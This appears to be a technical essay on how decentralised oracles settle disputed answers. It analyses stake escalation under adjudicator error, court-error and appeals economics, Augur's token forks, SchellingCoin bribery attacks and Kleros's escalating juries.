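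Someone who has already staked on the truth will tolerate a higher error rate than someone deciding whether to post a first stake. With doubling stakes and no fee, a person who posted all the earlier honest stakes has about *B*/3 in the dispute and loses it if she stops, so she does better to continue as long as the error rate is below 50%. But if she expects the liar to fight to the end, the whole series of stakes is profitable only when the error rate is below 33%, so above that rate she has no reason to post the first one.

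The adjudicator's fee makes the limit stricter because it reduces a newcomer's return. With a $20,000 fee, a final stake of $40,960 returns 13%, so newcomers drop out once the error rate passes 12%. With a final stake of $163,840, they stay until the error rate reaches 29%.

### The liar's bound

Now suppose Yes is the tentative outcome and the liar can post the last stake. Stakes double, winners earn 50%, and there is no fee. His earlier stakes come to about *B*/3, so he has three possible results:

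- If he stops, he loses *B*/3.
- If he continues and the adjudicator rules correctly, he loses 4*B*/3.
- If he continues and the adjudicator errs, he gains 2*B*/3 and the outside prize *V*.

Compared with stopping, he either loses another *B* or ends up better off by *B* and the prize. Continuing doesn't pay if (1 − *e*)*B* is greater than *e*(*B* + *V*), or

*B* > *eV* / (1 − 2*e*).

If someone could gain $1 million by lying, a final stake of $20,480 deters him only if the adjudicator's error rate is below about 2%. A final stake of $163,840 deters him at error rates up to about 12%.

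The table compares the two requirements. The middle column includes the $20,000 fee, so *B* must be above 1.5*C*(1 − *e*)/(1 − 3*e*). The last column omits the fee, and including it would lower those figures by about 2%.

| Error rate | Final stake at which honest disputers profit | Final stake at which the liar gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | Any |
| 2% | $31,300 | $20,800 |
| 5% | $33,500 | $55,600 |
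| 10% | $38,600 | $125,000 |
| 20% | $60,000 | $333,000 |
| 30% | $210,000 | $750,000 |
| One third | No stake is enough | $1 million |

With an outside prize this large, the liar's bound is the harder one to satisfy at error rates from about 3% up to the point where honest disputers drop out. The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes the liar posts the final stake. If an honest person's stake triggers the ruling, the liar's own last stake is half that size. At the same 50% return, the final stake must then be twice as large to deter him.

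### How the bounds affect earlier rounds

If the error rate is above the disputer's bound, honest people withdraw from every round. Suppose someone can stake $20 to correct a $10 lie, and she expects the liar to take the dispute to the final adjudicator, where she would either win $10 or lose $20. On average, she makes $1 if the error rate is 30% but loses 50 cents if it is 35%, so at 35% she doesn't dispute.

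A slightly worse adjudicator can make the scheme much less reliable. At a 30% error rate, people challenge lies, and 70% of the rulings that follow are correct. At 35%, nobody new challenges them, so the liar wins with his first $10 and the adjudicator never hears the case.

When the error rate is above the liar's bound but below the disputer's, both sides are willing to go to a ruling because each makes money on average. If the adjudicator errs 10% of the time and the liar posts the final stake of $20,480, he has a 10% chance of gaining about $1,014,000 and a 90% chance of losing $27,300. Ignoring the fee, he makes about $77,000 per attempt on average. One contested answer in ten ends up false, as it would if the adjudicator were asked directly, so escalation only adds delay and expense.

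This also affects honest people in the early rounds. While the liar's bound holds, someone who corrects a $10 lie can expect the liar to give up. Once it fails, she risks her $20 on the ruling and has to wait for the whole dispute to finish. People who dislike risk or need their money soon may stop disputing, even though disputing pays on average.

Adding rounds doesn't solve this, because each extra round is another bet on the same ruling and gives the adjudicator no new evidence. A larger final stake helps against the liar only while the adjudicator's error rate is below 50%. It doesn't raise the 33% limit for honest disputers, which depends on how fast stakes grow.

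A designer could instead make stakes grow more slowly. If they grew by a fifth each round, the return would be 83% and the disputer's bound would rise to 45%. But the stakes would take 42 rounds to pass $20,000, and the bound would still be below 50%, the error rate at which a ruling is no better than a coin toss.

### Random and predictable errors

These calculations treat every case as equally likely to go wrong, but people can often tell which cases are more likely to. Rasmusen (1995), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, distinguishes errors that a plaintiff can foresee from those he can't. A plaintiff may know that he caused an accident himself but that a credible witness believes otherwise, and he can use that knowledge to decide whether to sue. Knowing only that the judge's attention will wander at some point during the trial doesn't help him decide.

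Two adjudicators might each get 5% of 1,000 questions wrong in different ways. A careless adjudicator has a 5% chance of error on every question, and a final stake of $55,600 can deter a liar with $1 million to gain. A biased adjudicator is certain to be right on 950 questions and wrong on the other 50, and everyone knows which ones. On those 50, a liar risks nothing by going to a ruling, so no stake can deter him.

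Everyone expects a false ruling on these 50 questions, so they settle on the false answer in the earlier rounds. Nobody calls the adjudicator, so these errors never appear in its record. The adjudicator could have a perfect record in the cases it hears while the scheme gives 50 false answers.

Honest disputers may do even worse if only the liar can predict the adjudicator's errors. Suppose strangers believe the error rate is 5%, but the liar picks questions on which it is 60%. If winners earn a 50% return, the strangers lose an average of 40 cents for every dollar they stake. After a few losses, they may stop disputing his answers even on questions where the adjudicator would side with them.

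An adjudicator could try to correct for this. Rasmusen models a court that knows plaintiffs are more likely to sue when the evidence exaggerates their losses. If the evidence suggests damages of $10,000, the court's best estimate might be $8,000. When plaintiffs can predict the court's errors and the court doesn't know what damages are typical, it should reduce every award. When plaintiffs can't predict the errors, the court may need to raise the award in a case that looks weak, because suing suggests that the plaintiff knows his losses are larger than they look.

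An adjudicator that must answer Yes or No can't award 80% of a Yes, but it could demand stronger evidence for answers that are usually false. A scheme could also refuse some kinds of question. Rasmusen suggests something similar for shareholders who sue because a company's share price fell after it changed suppliers. Such changes almost always benefit shareholders, so most of these suits that seemed valid would seem so only because the court had made a mistake, and the court might do better not to hear this kind of suit.

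### Which cases reach a ruling

Disputed questions are likely to be harder than ordinary ones, even without a liar who picks his cases. The best-known explanation comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 article *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains their model and reviews the evidence for it.

In the model, each case is a point on a line showing how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff should win on one side of the standard and lose on the other. Both parties estimate the case's position with some error. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the damages.

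If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower gives her 16%. That gap of 34 percentage points can easily lead to a trial. If she places the case two standard deviations below the standard, she gives herself about 2%, and a defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower gives her 0.1%. They disagree just as much about the facts, but their predictions are so close that they will probably settle.

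Stake escalation should select cases in a similar way. At a 50% return, a newcomer needs to be at least 67% sure of winning. If one person's estimate is half a standard deviation above the decision standard and another's is half a standard deviation below it, each is 69% sure of winning, so both will stake. If the evidence clearly favours one side, the other has little reason to continue unless it has something to gain outside the scheme.

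Priest and Klein assume that the court always finds the truth. If the adjudicator instead reads the evidence with the same spread of error as the parties, it is much more likely to err in close cases:

| Distance from the standard, in standard deviations | Chance of a wrong ruling |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 40% |

A final stake of $20,480 deters a liar with $1 million to gain only in cases more than about two standard deviations from the standard. Honest newcomers stop disputing in cases within about 0.43 standard deviations of the standard, even without a fee.

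A good overall record can therefore be misleading. Suppose an adjudicator would get 1% of undisputed questions and 30% of disputed ones wrong. If people dispute 1.5% of questions, the rate Kota reports for UMA, the adjudicator would get about 1.4% of all questions wrong. A designer who relied on that figure might think a final stake of $20,480 was enough, when the 30% error rate on disputed questions requires $750,000.

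There is strong evidence that trials are not a random sample of disputes, but they don't always differ from settled cases in the same direction. Klerman and Lee describe a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts review medical malpractice claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that didn't, so parties were more likely to settle the good claims. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions. For a time, judges sent settled cases to juries anyway, and the juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases that hadn't settled.

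Priest and Klein's more famous prediction is that plaintiffs' win rate at trial will approach half as the parties' predictions become more accurate, if both sides have equal stakes. Most studies find that plaintiffs don't win half, but this is a weak test because the stakes are often unequal and many cases still go to trial. Klerman and Lee also report that in models where one side knows more than the other, the better-informed party tends to win more often. So a designer can expect disputed cases to be unusual, but should measure how often the adjudicator gets them wrong rather than assume that half of them are decided by chance.

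### Errors and appeals in court

Legal economists have studied how court errors affect people's willingness to obey the law. Schwartz's *Legal Error* (1998) describes a model in which people simply choose whether to comply, and associates it with Ivan Png and with Polinsky and Shavell, whose *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989) is a standard reference. Wrongful acquittals reduce the expected penalty for breaking the law, while wrongful convictions make obeying it less worthwhile because people may have to pay the penalty anyway.

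Suppose the fine is $1,000 and the court acquits 10% of guilty defendants and convicts 10% of innocent ones. A guilty defendant expects to pay $900 and an innocent one $100, so breaking the law adds only $800 to the expected fine. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that standard theory therefore treats the two errors as equally harmful to deterrence, even though many people think it is worse to convict the innocent.

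If the adjudicator lets off a liar with probability *e* and fines an honest party with the same probability, the fine's deterrent effect is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The same factor appears in the liar's bound. In a stake-escalation scheme, a single wrong ruling makes both errors, since it lets the liar off and takes the honest disputer's money.

Errors can instead make people too careful when they choose how much care to take. Schwartz gives the example of drivers who go more slowly than they should because this reduces their chance of being wrongly held liable. A Yes or No answer leaves no room for such extra care, so the simpler model fits better. Schwartz also warns that there is little evidence on how often courts err or how people respond. Scheme designers have a similar problem, since they can count an adjudicator's mistakes only when the truth later comes out or they have a more reliable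 way to check.

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals help courts correct errors by using what the losing party knows. Someone who knows that a court wrongly ruled against them has more reason to appeal than someone who knows that the ruling was right, so the higher court can correct errors while hearing only some of the cases. Stake escalation likewise leaves honest people to decide which answers deserve a closer look.

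Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) shows how a fee can discourage appeals against right rulings. Suppose a successful appeal is worth $1,000, and the higher court reverses 90% of wrong rulings and 10% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $900 on average after a wrong ruling and $100 after a right one. If appealing costs $50, people will appeal in both cases. A $200 fee raises the cost to $250, so people appeal only after a wrong ruling. If appealing cost more than $900, a subsidy could have the same effect.

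A large outside prize can make it impossible to set a flat fee that deters liars but not honest people. Suppose the adjudicator is wrong 10% of the time. A liar who would gain $1 million from a reversal would pay up to $100,000 to try for one, while an honest stranger who would earn $10,000 would pay at most $9,000, so any flat fee that deters the liar also deters the stranger. A stake that only the loser forfeits works better, because the liar has a 90% chance of losing it and the stranger has a 10% chance.

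Edward Schwartz objected that Shavell's appeal judges ignore what they could learn from the fact that somebody appealed. Shavell replied that law teachers he consulted thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite that fact as a reason for a ruling. Ignoring such evidence is especially important in a stake-escalation scheme, because if the adjudicator treated a $20,480 stake on No as evidence for No, a liar could improve his chances by posting it.

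An appeal above the final adjudicator would help only if the higher body made fewer errors in the cases it heard. Its ruling would then be final, and its error rate would determine both bounds. Shavell (2010) also finds that appeals are worth hearing only when the chance of reversal is high enough to justify the cost. When the chance is just above that threshold, he recommends that the higher court first decide whether to take the case, which saves the cost of a full appeal if it declines.

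### Larger panels

A panel can reduce random errors. If each judge is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three judges and 0.9% with five. The final stake needed to deter the liar falls from $125,000 with one judge to about $30,000 with three and $9,000 with five.

But the stakes also have to pay for the panel. If each judge costs $20,000, honest disputers need a final stake of about $96,000 to make a profit with three judges and $153,000 with five. With one judge, the final stake has to be $125,000 because of the liar. Three judges therefore allow the smallest final stake. These figures ignore the steps in the stake schedule, which would raise all three to $163,840.

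Judges who read the same evidence may make the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence misleads every judge in 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time overall, a panel of three is wrong 5.8% of the time and a panel of five 5.1%. Adding more such judges cannot bring the panel's error rate below 5%.

Shared errors are also the easiest for a liar to exploit. If he can recognise which cases have misleading evidence, he can choose those and win every time. Even independent judges don't help when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 60% chance of error in a particular case, the majority of a panel of five will be wrong 68% of the time.

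### Better ways to compare arguments

Changing what the adjudicator asks for may help more than adding judges. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who doesn't know the answer but can check individual arguments. They are interested in debates between AI systems, though their main example is a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage rises have tended to help productivity.

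Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four historical examples. A politician checks the examples, and an economist loses if any of theirs doesn't support their side. Suppose 32 examples support one side and 8 support the other. Both economists can find four, so the politician learns nothing just from seeing them. But the economist with 32 has many more sets of four to choose from.

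Heckett and Conitzer use this difference by having the politician publish a random ranking of all possible submissions in advance. Whoever submits the higher-ranked one wins. The stronger side can form 35,960 sets of four examples and the weaker side only 70, so the weaker side has about a 0.2% chance of holding the highest-ranked set. If the examples were split 22 to 18, that chance would be 29%.

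The method therefore works best in lopsided cases, but disputes tend to involve close ones. It also requires the right side to have more arguments that the adjudicator can check than the wrong side has. Heckett and Conitzer prove that if the debaters know which arguments their opponent could make, better rules can reduce the error much faster as the imbalance grows.

### Refunds for unclear questions

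The adjudicator could also refund everyone's stakes instead of choosing an answer when the evidence is too close. Suppose that without refunds it would be wrong in 30% of close cases. With refunds, it returns the stakes in 50% of close cases, rules correctly in 40% and errs in 10%. If a winning stake earns a 50% profit, an honest newcomer's average profit rises from 5 cents to 10 cents per dollar staked.

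Refunds help the liar too. His chance of winning falls from 30% to 10%, but half the time he gets all his money back. Without a fee, the final stake needed to deter him is $750,000 with or without refunds. Refunds also let a griefer force expensive rulings on questions he has deliberately made unclear. A scheme can prevent this by deducting the adjudicator's fee from the stakes before refunding the rest.

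Williams and Peterson treat "Invalid" as an answer that people must back with their own stakes. If it wins, its backers are paid from the stakes on Yes and No. This rewards people for pointing out bad questions, and the liar no longer gets his stake back. But an honest person who backed Yes also loses her stake, so people may avoid any question that the adjudicator might find unclear.

Outside bets make the problem harder. If a betting market also returns its customers' money when a question is ruled unclear, someone about to lose a $500,000 bet on No can recover all of it by getting that ruling. He may find it easier to make the evidence confusing than to make a false answer look true.

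## A token split as the final ruling

After a fork, people choose which version of the system, or *branch*, to go on using, so a liar has no judge to bribe. The fork works only if enough people prefer the branch with the true answer.

### Buterin's alarm

In 2015, Buterin worked out the idea for a system whose token holders vote on questions. In his simplest version, every disagreement splits the system. Each branch has its own currency and rewards the people who voted for its answer. He admits that this is really a reputation system, because it records who voted for what and lets users decide which group to ask next time. But users don't have time to choose a branch for every question, so his practical version splits only when somebody raises an alarm:

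1. Token holders vote Yes or No. Suppose each member of the majority earns $1 and the minority earns nothing. Everyone's deposit stays frozen for an hour.
2. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can raise the alarm by depositing $50, which splits the system into a Yes branch and a No branch.
3. On the branch that keeps the original result, the person who raised the alarm loses the $50. On the other branch she gets it back and makes another $50.
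4. On each branch, voters who backed that branch's answer earn $5 and the others lose $10.

The table shows what a voter earns if Yes is true and, after a split, only money on the Yes branch has any value.

| What most others do | She votes Yes | She votes No | She opposes the majority and raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Yes, no alarm | $1 | $0 | −$60 |
| Vote Yes, one other alarm | $5 | −$10 | −$35 |
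| Vote No, no alarm | $0 | $1 | $55 |
| Vote No, one other alarm | $5 | −$10 | $30 |

Voting No is never her best choice. If the others vote Yes, she should join them, and if they vote No, she should vote Yes and raise the alarm. Buterin concludes that the only equilibrium is for everyone to vote Yes.

This argument has a small gap, because it covers only voters who know what the others will do. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 48% chance that most others will vote Yes, and expects nobody else to raise the alarm. She can expect 48 cents from voting Yes, 52 cents from voting No, and a loss of 20 cents from raising the alarm. But if she sees even a 0.3% chance that somebody else will raise it, Yes is again better than No.

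The result depends much more on what users do after a split. Buterin calls it a "maximally generous assumption" that they quickly abandon the false branch. If everyone expected them to abandon the true branch, a lone voter who raised the alarm against a No majority would expect to lose $60, and the false answer would stand.

Some users are programs that can't tell which answer is true. Buterin suggests that they follow the branch whose currency has the higher market price. An attacker could push up the price of the false branch for a while, but only by buying tokens that she expects to be almost worthless once she stops buying.

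### Augur's fork

Augur puts its long series of disputes before the split. Once a single stake reaches 2.5% of all REP, the fork proceeds as follows:

- Augur creates a branch for each answer. A question with two answers gets three branches, because Invalid has its own.
- The original platform locks. People can go on trading existing bets there, but they can't open new markets and no market can settle.
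- Holders have up to 60 days to move their REP to a branch, and they can't move it back. REP staked on an answer in the dispute can go only to that answer's branch. The period ends early if more than half of all REP moves to one branch.
- The branch with the most REP wins. Its answer settles the disputed market, and the other unsettled markets can move only to that branch.

REP is valuable because it entitles holders to a share of the fees that bettors pay. Augur's designers expect bettors to avoid a branch whose token holders have lied, even if that branch wins, so REP on it should earn no fees and lose its value. If they are right, a liar could get No recorded as the answer only by making her own tokens worthless.

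People who staked on the true answer receive extra REP on the true branch, whichever branch wins. The reward is 50% in the 2018 edition of *Augur* and 40% in the 2019 edition, *Augur* v2.0. Augur creates new tokens to pay this reward.

### How valuable the token must be

A liar who wins the fork can gain far more than the money in the disputed market. If she also holds most of the REP on the winning branch, she can settle every other open market as she likes and, at worst, take all the money in them. The designers compare this potential gain with the cost of winning the fork.

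| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | Number of REP tokens |
| *P* | Price of a token on the true branch |
| *P*_f | Price of a token on the false branch |
| *S* | Share of all tokens that move to the true branch |
| *I*_a | Money in Augur's unsettled markets |
| *I*_p | Money in outside bets that pay out on Augur's answers |

The liar has to move slightly more than *SM* tokens to the false branch, and each one loses *P* − *P*_f of its value. The cost of corruption is therefore (*P* − *P*_f)*SM*, and the most she can gain is *I*_a + *I*_p. If *S* is above one half, she can't win at all, because there aren't enough tokens left. Otherwise the fork is safe only if the total value of the tokens satisfies

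*PM* > (*I*_a + *I*_p)*P* / ((*P* − *P*_f)*S*).

The 2018 edition assumes that tokens on the false branch are worth nothing, that 20% of tokens reach the true branch, and that outside bets are at most half the size of Augur's own. With $1 million in Augur's markets and $500,000 outside, the tokens must be worth at least $1.5 million divided by 0.2, or $7.5 million. The 2018 figure of 7.5 times the money in Augur's markets comes from this calculation.

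The v2.0 edition lowers the figure to 3, almost entirely by assuming a higher turnout:

| | 2018 edition | v2.0 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that miss the deadline | Can still move later | Locked for good |
| Assumed share reaching the true branch | 20% | 50% |
| Outside bets, relative to Augur's own | 50% | 50% |
| Minimum token value, relative to money in Augur's markets | 7.5 times | 3 times |

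In 2018, holders who moved in time received a 5% bonus. Under v2.0, holders who don't move lose their tokens, so the designers expect almost everyone to move. They also expect an attacker to move no more tokens than she needs, about half, which leaves the other half for the true branch.

For extra safety, v2.0 aims for a token value of 5 times the money in Augur's markets. With the same allowance for outside bets, that is enough as long as at least 30% of tokens reach the true branch. If only 20% did, as the 2018 edition assumed, that target would be too low.

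At the June 2026 price of about $0.88, all 11 million REP were worth about $9.7 million. That was enough to protect about $1.3 million in Augur's markets under the 2018 formula, or about $3.2 million under the v2.0 formula. The liar in the running example, who has $1 million to gain, would profit from an attack only if less than about 10% of tokens reached the true branch. This ignores her own purchases, which would probably push up the price.

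### Who pays for the token's value

Williams and Peterson state a similar requirement, which they call the *economic soundness condition*:

*I* < ½(*p* − *p*′)|*T*|.

Here *I* is the total that token holders as a group could gain from a false answer, |*T*| is the number of tokens, *p* is the price of a token in good standing, and *p*′ is the price of one that users have rejected. The condition comes from a simple oracle that forks over every question. Whoever asks the next question pays a fee to the holders who told the truth last time and drops those who lied or abstained. The ½ appears because the true answer can lose only if the holders of at least half the tokens lie or abstain.

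They then ask whether fees alone could make the tokens valuable enough. Suppose a betting site settles *n* equally large elections a year, one after another, and charges a share *x* of all bets each time. If investors want a yearly return of *Y* on the tokens, the tokens will be worth *nxI*/*Y* in total. The condition then holds when

*x* > 2*Y*/*n*.

If investors want a 30% annual return and the site settles one election a month, bettors must pay a fee of more than 5%. With one big election a year, the fee would have to be 60%, and nobody would use the site. With weekly elections and a 25% return, a 1% fee is enough. An oracle can therefore afford a token split only if it collects fees so often that small ones add up to a large share of the amount at risk at any one time.

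Augur adjusts its fee to keep the token valuable enough. In v2.0 the fee starts at 1% and can range from 0.01% to 33.3%. If the tokens are worth half the target, the fee doubles, which should raise the price of REP or discourage new bets. Augur adjusts the fee only once a week, so a sudden rush of bets on a sporting event can leave the platform exposed. Aiming for a token value of 5 times the money at stake instead of 3 leaves room for the money at stake to jump by about 67%. To make these adjustments, v2.0 relies on trusted third parties for the price of REP.

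### Turnout

The 2018 edition also works through some alternative cases:

| Share reaching the true branch | Outside bets, relative to Augur's own | Price of false tokens, relative to true ones | Token value needed, relative to money in Augur's markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | None | 0% | 2 times |
| 20% | Equal | 5% | 10.5 times |
| 5% | Double | 5% | 63 times |

Turnout makes the biggest difference. The threat of losing their tokens gives holders a strong reason to move them, but only if they hear about the fork. Someone who has forgotten about their REP loses it without making the attack any harder. The economic soundness condition doesn't reflect this problem because it counts abstainers' losses as part of the cost of a false answer. If 60% of tokens belong to holders who don't notice the fork and 15% go to the true branch, a liar needs only slightly more than 15% to win, and the abstainers'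 losses cost her nothing.

Choosing early is also risky. When a blockchain splits, people who owned a coin before the split usually own one on each side. But an Augur holder has to pick one branch, and loses everything if customers prefer another. In a close contest she might wait to see which branch others choose, although v2.0 gives her only until the deadline.

### The value of the false branch

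If tokens on the false branch kept half their value, the minimum token value in v2.0 would double from 3 to 6 times the money in Augur's markets. If they kept all of it, lying would cost nothing, and no token value would be high enough to deter it.

A false branch could keep some value because Augur can't copy the money locked in its existing bets, and that money goes to the winning branch. Buterin anticipated this difficulty in 2015, when he wrote that a system can safely split only if it controls nothing of value that belongs to the system beneath it.

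### Outside bets

Augur can count the money in its own markets but not in outside bets, so its designers accept that nobody can be certain the fork is safe. Their 50% allowance for outside bets is a guess, although they had seen no significant outside betting as of 2019.

Outside betting sites increase the gain from a false answer. They also don't have to pay REP holders, so they can charge lower fees and draw customers away from Augur, which reduces the value of the token that protects both Augur and the outside sites. Williams and Peterson conjecture that no public oracle can solve this problem.

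### Future customers as judges

A smart contract can't tell the two branches apart, for the reason given in the symmetry argument. The fork breaks the symmetry by bringing in people who can see the world and want true answers to their next questions. Williams and Peterson say openly that token holders decide what the oracle answers and later customers decide whether that answer was true.

These customers have only a weak reason to judge honestly. In Williams and Peterson's model of a single question, the customer earns the same whether she drops the liars or the truth-tellers. She has a reason to drop the liars only when she considers future questions, and honesty is one of several equilibria. Williams and Peterson reply that people who don't intend to play honestly would have no reason to use the oracle. That is plausible for someone who needs election results every month, but less so for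 someone with a large bet on No, who may not care what happens to the platform afterwards.

To know which tokens are in good standing, a newcomer also has to work out the true answer to every question that has ever gone to a fork. Williams and Peterson added dispute rounds partly to keep the number of those questions small.

Customers can judge only if the truth is plain to them. The 2018 edition gives an example from 2006, when the betting site TradeSports took bets on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which hadn't given it. TradeSports ruled that the launch had not met the conditions.

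The Strategy question on Polymarket raised the same problem in 2026. According to The Block's *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum* (2026), Strategy confirmed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, before the deadline. But its filing came out on 1 June, and Polymarket settled the market as No. Two traders who had bet on Yes sued in July, claiming that Polymarket had changed the terms afterwards.

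If a question like this caused an Augur fork, some honest holders would choose the branch that counts the sale and others the branch that counts the filing. Customers might divide the same way, and both tokens could keep some value, so a liar with money on one side would lose much less by joining it. Augur's designers describe such a split as the worst case for ambiguous questions.

Someone could also create this confusion deliberately. The designers imagine a market creator who names her own website as the official source and changes the answer posted there after every dispute. Whatever the final answer, some honest people lose their stakes. Other REP holders can't ignore the market, because if it reaches a fork, every holder has to choose a branch.

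### Splitting Ethereum itself

If all of Ethereum split, each branch would have its own ether, so the problem of money that can't be copied would disappear. An oracle's designers could rely on such a split as a last resort, expecting the whole community to abandon any branch on which the oracle gave a false answer.

In a 2023 essay, *Don't overload Ethereum's consensus*, Buterin accepted that applications could reuse the money people stake to secure Ethereum, but warned against counting on the community to split the chain when an application fails. Ethereum's users have to agree on which transactions are valid, which their computers can check. If they also had to rule on elections or exchange rates, a political dispute could divide a network that millions of people use for other things.

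One response is to split a separate token instead of Ethereum. In 2024 EigenLayer, a service that lets people reuse staked ether, proposed such a token, EIGEN, which can fork over faults that any reasonable observer would recognise. This protects Ethereum from a split, but an EIGEN fork, like a REP fork, can't copy the ether held in an application.

### The Moon Fork

Zoltu organised Augur's first fork, known as the Moon Fork. The Defiant reported that it was under way and that holders had two months to move their REP.

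The Moon Fork is a good test of turnout. Omelchenko reported that Zoltu's team had to build new software before the fork could start, because Augur's old interface no longer loaded properly and holders had no easy way to report or move their tokens. Holders also had months of warning, which they might not get before a real attack. But a fork that removes inattentive holders should raise turnout the next time.

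It provides much less evidence about whether a fork can resist a well-funded liar. There was almost nothing to steal because no markets were active, and customers could easily check what had happened on the moon mission.

### Augur Lituus

In January 2026 the Lituus Foundation, which now oversees Augur's development, published a white paper for a successor called Augur Lituus. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, the main change is that the system creates new REP after a fork and auctions it. This dilutes any majority an attacker has bought, so she has to buy control again.

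The white paper puts the cost of an attack at about 134% of the tokens' total value, up from about 92% under the old design. The older figure is well above the 50% that follows from the assumptions in v2.0, so the two papers must calculate the cost differently. If the 134% figure is right, tokens worth $9.7 million could protect about $13 million, including outside bets.

The foundation wants other prediction markets and financial services to rely on Lituus for answers. That could bring in more fees, but it would also put more money at risk from a single false answer. The cost of an attack still has an upper limit, while the possible gain doesn't.

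The white paper also describes telling the truth as "strictly dominant", which would make it the best choice whatever anyone else does. A second purchase makes an attack more expensive but doesn't make telling the truth strictly dominant. If everyone expects customers to settle on the No branch, a holder who moves her REP to the Yes branch still loses it.

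## Token votes and juries as the final ruling

A scheme can avoid splitting its token by letting people vote and treating the majority's answer as final. A vote takes days instead of months, and everyone stays on the same system. But the smart contract pays voters for agreeing with the majority, and it pays them the same amount whether the majority is right or wrong.

### SchellingCoin

Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed the model that most later votes follow. His example is the price of ether in dollars. Each participant submits a price in coded form, so that nobody can copy it, and then reveals it. The system sorts the prices and pays everyone whose price falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In a Yes or No vote, it would pay the majority. Buterin expected the truth to be the focal point, and compared this to police questioning suspects in separate rooms.

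He also saw how it could fail. Anyone with more than half the votes controls the answer. Someone with 49% could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow for fear of ending up in the minority. Voters who own contracts that depend on the price might also nudge their answers in a profitable direction while staying within the range that earns a reward.

In theory, someone with only 1% of the votes could win by adding a tiny bribe. Buterin thought this absurd in practice, because people don't reason that far ahead and would struggle to coordinate on a false answer. Less than a year later, he described a bribe that doesn't require this coordination.

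### The P + epsilon attack

The computer scientist Andrew Miller devised the attack. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) named it after the size of the bribe, which is the normal reward *P* plus a small extra amount, epsilon.

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question whose true answer is Yes. Each member of the majority earns $10, and the minority earns nothing. The liar promises $11 to everyone who votes No, but only if Yes wins.

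| | She votes Yes | She votes No |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote Yes | $10 | $11, from the liar |
| Most others vote No | $0 | $10 |

Voting No pays more whatever the others do. If everyone works this out, No wins and the liar owes nothing. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail does better by joining it, because the liar will pay her if she ends up in the minority.

To make his promise believable, the liar must lock up $5,500 in a smart contract, enough to pay everyone if the maximum of 500 people vote No and lose. He gets the money back if he wins, and with $1 million to gain, the risk is easily worth taking.

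Confiscating the deposits of those who vote with the minority requires the liar to have more money available. If each deposit is $1,000, he must promise $1,011 per person and lock up $505,500 in total. The attack still costs him nothing if it works. Voters could agree that 49% of them will take the bribe while 51% keep Yes ahead, but each of the 51% would then earn more by switching.

The forum post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* suggests that even a plain SchellingCoin may have some resistance to such bribes. One possible defence is a rival bribe, in which someone who would lose money if No won promises $11 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins. Each voter now wants to be in the minority, so neither vote is always best and the votes should split about evenly. Whichever briber fails to get the answer he wanted must pay about $5,500. The attack is no longer free, but the result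 is close to random.

Buterin points out that Bitcoin's method of adding blocks is open to the same attack in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough people are altruistic that attackers doubt they will succeed.

### Juries that grow with each appeal

Buterin also considered letting each vote decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later vote as well. But if the attacker paid enough to corrupt one vote far in the future, voters in the round before it would expect this and lose their incentive to vote honestly, and so would voters in each earlier round, back to the present.

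Kleros pays its jurors in a similar way, within a single dispute. People stake a token called PNK to become jurors, and the system draws a panel at random, giving larger stakes a better chance (Lesaege, George and Ast, *Kleros*, 2021). Anyone who loses can appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so a dispute can go through panels of 3, 7, 15 and 31. The last panel's ruling determines which jurors get paid on every panel. Jurors on the first panel therefore do best to vote as they expect the last panel to.

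Suppose each juror's fee is $12 and a juror who disagrees with the final ruling loses a $20 deposit. In a panel of three, the liar bribes two jurors to vote No, and the third votes Yes. If an appeal then reverses the ruling, the third juror collects $76, made up of all $36 in fees and the other two jurors' deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. If she expects the reversal, the liar must offer her more than $96 to vote No, since she would lose $20 instead of gaining $76. If she expects the last panel to rule for No, the liar doesn't need to offer her anything.

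Larger panels also make it harder to win through a lucky draw of jurors. If an attacker controls 30% of the staked tokens and all other jurors vote for the truth, he has a 22% chance of a majority on a panel of three and about a 1% chance on a panel of 31. But if he controls 60%, appeals that enlarge the panel from three to 31 raise his chance from 65% to about 87%. Kleros's last defence against such a majority is to split the token, though the 2021 paper describes the formal procedure only as a proposal.

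Jurors also need a reason to study the evidence. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) observes that if they earn a fixed fee and don't care who wins, they can vote at random. Lesaege and colleagues calculate when penalties prevent this. Suppose studying a case takes $10 worth of effort and gives a juror a 90% chance of matching the final ruling, while guessing gives her a 50% chance. If the fee and deposit are as above and the other two jurors are careful, she makes about $2 on average by studying the case and loses about $2 by guessing.

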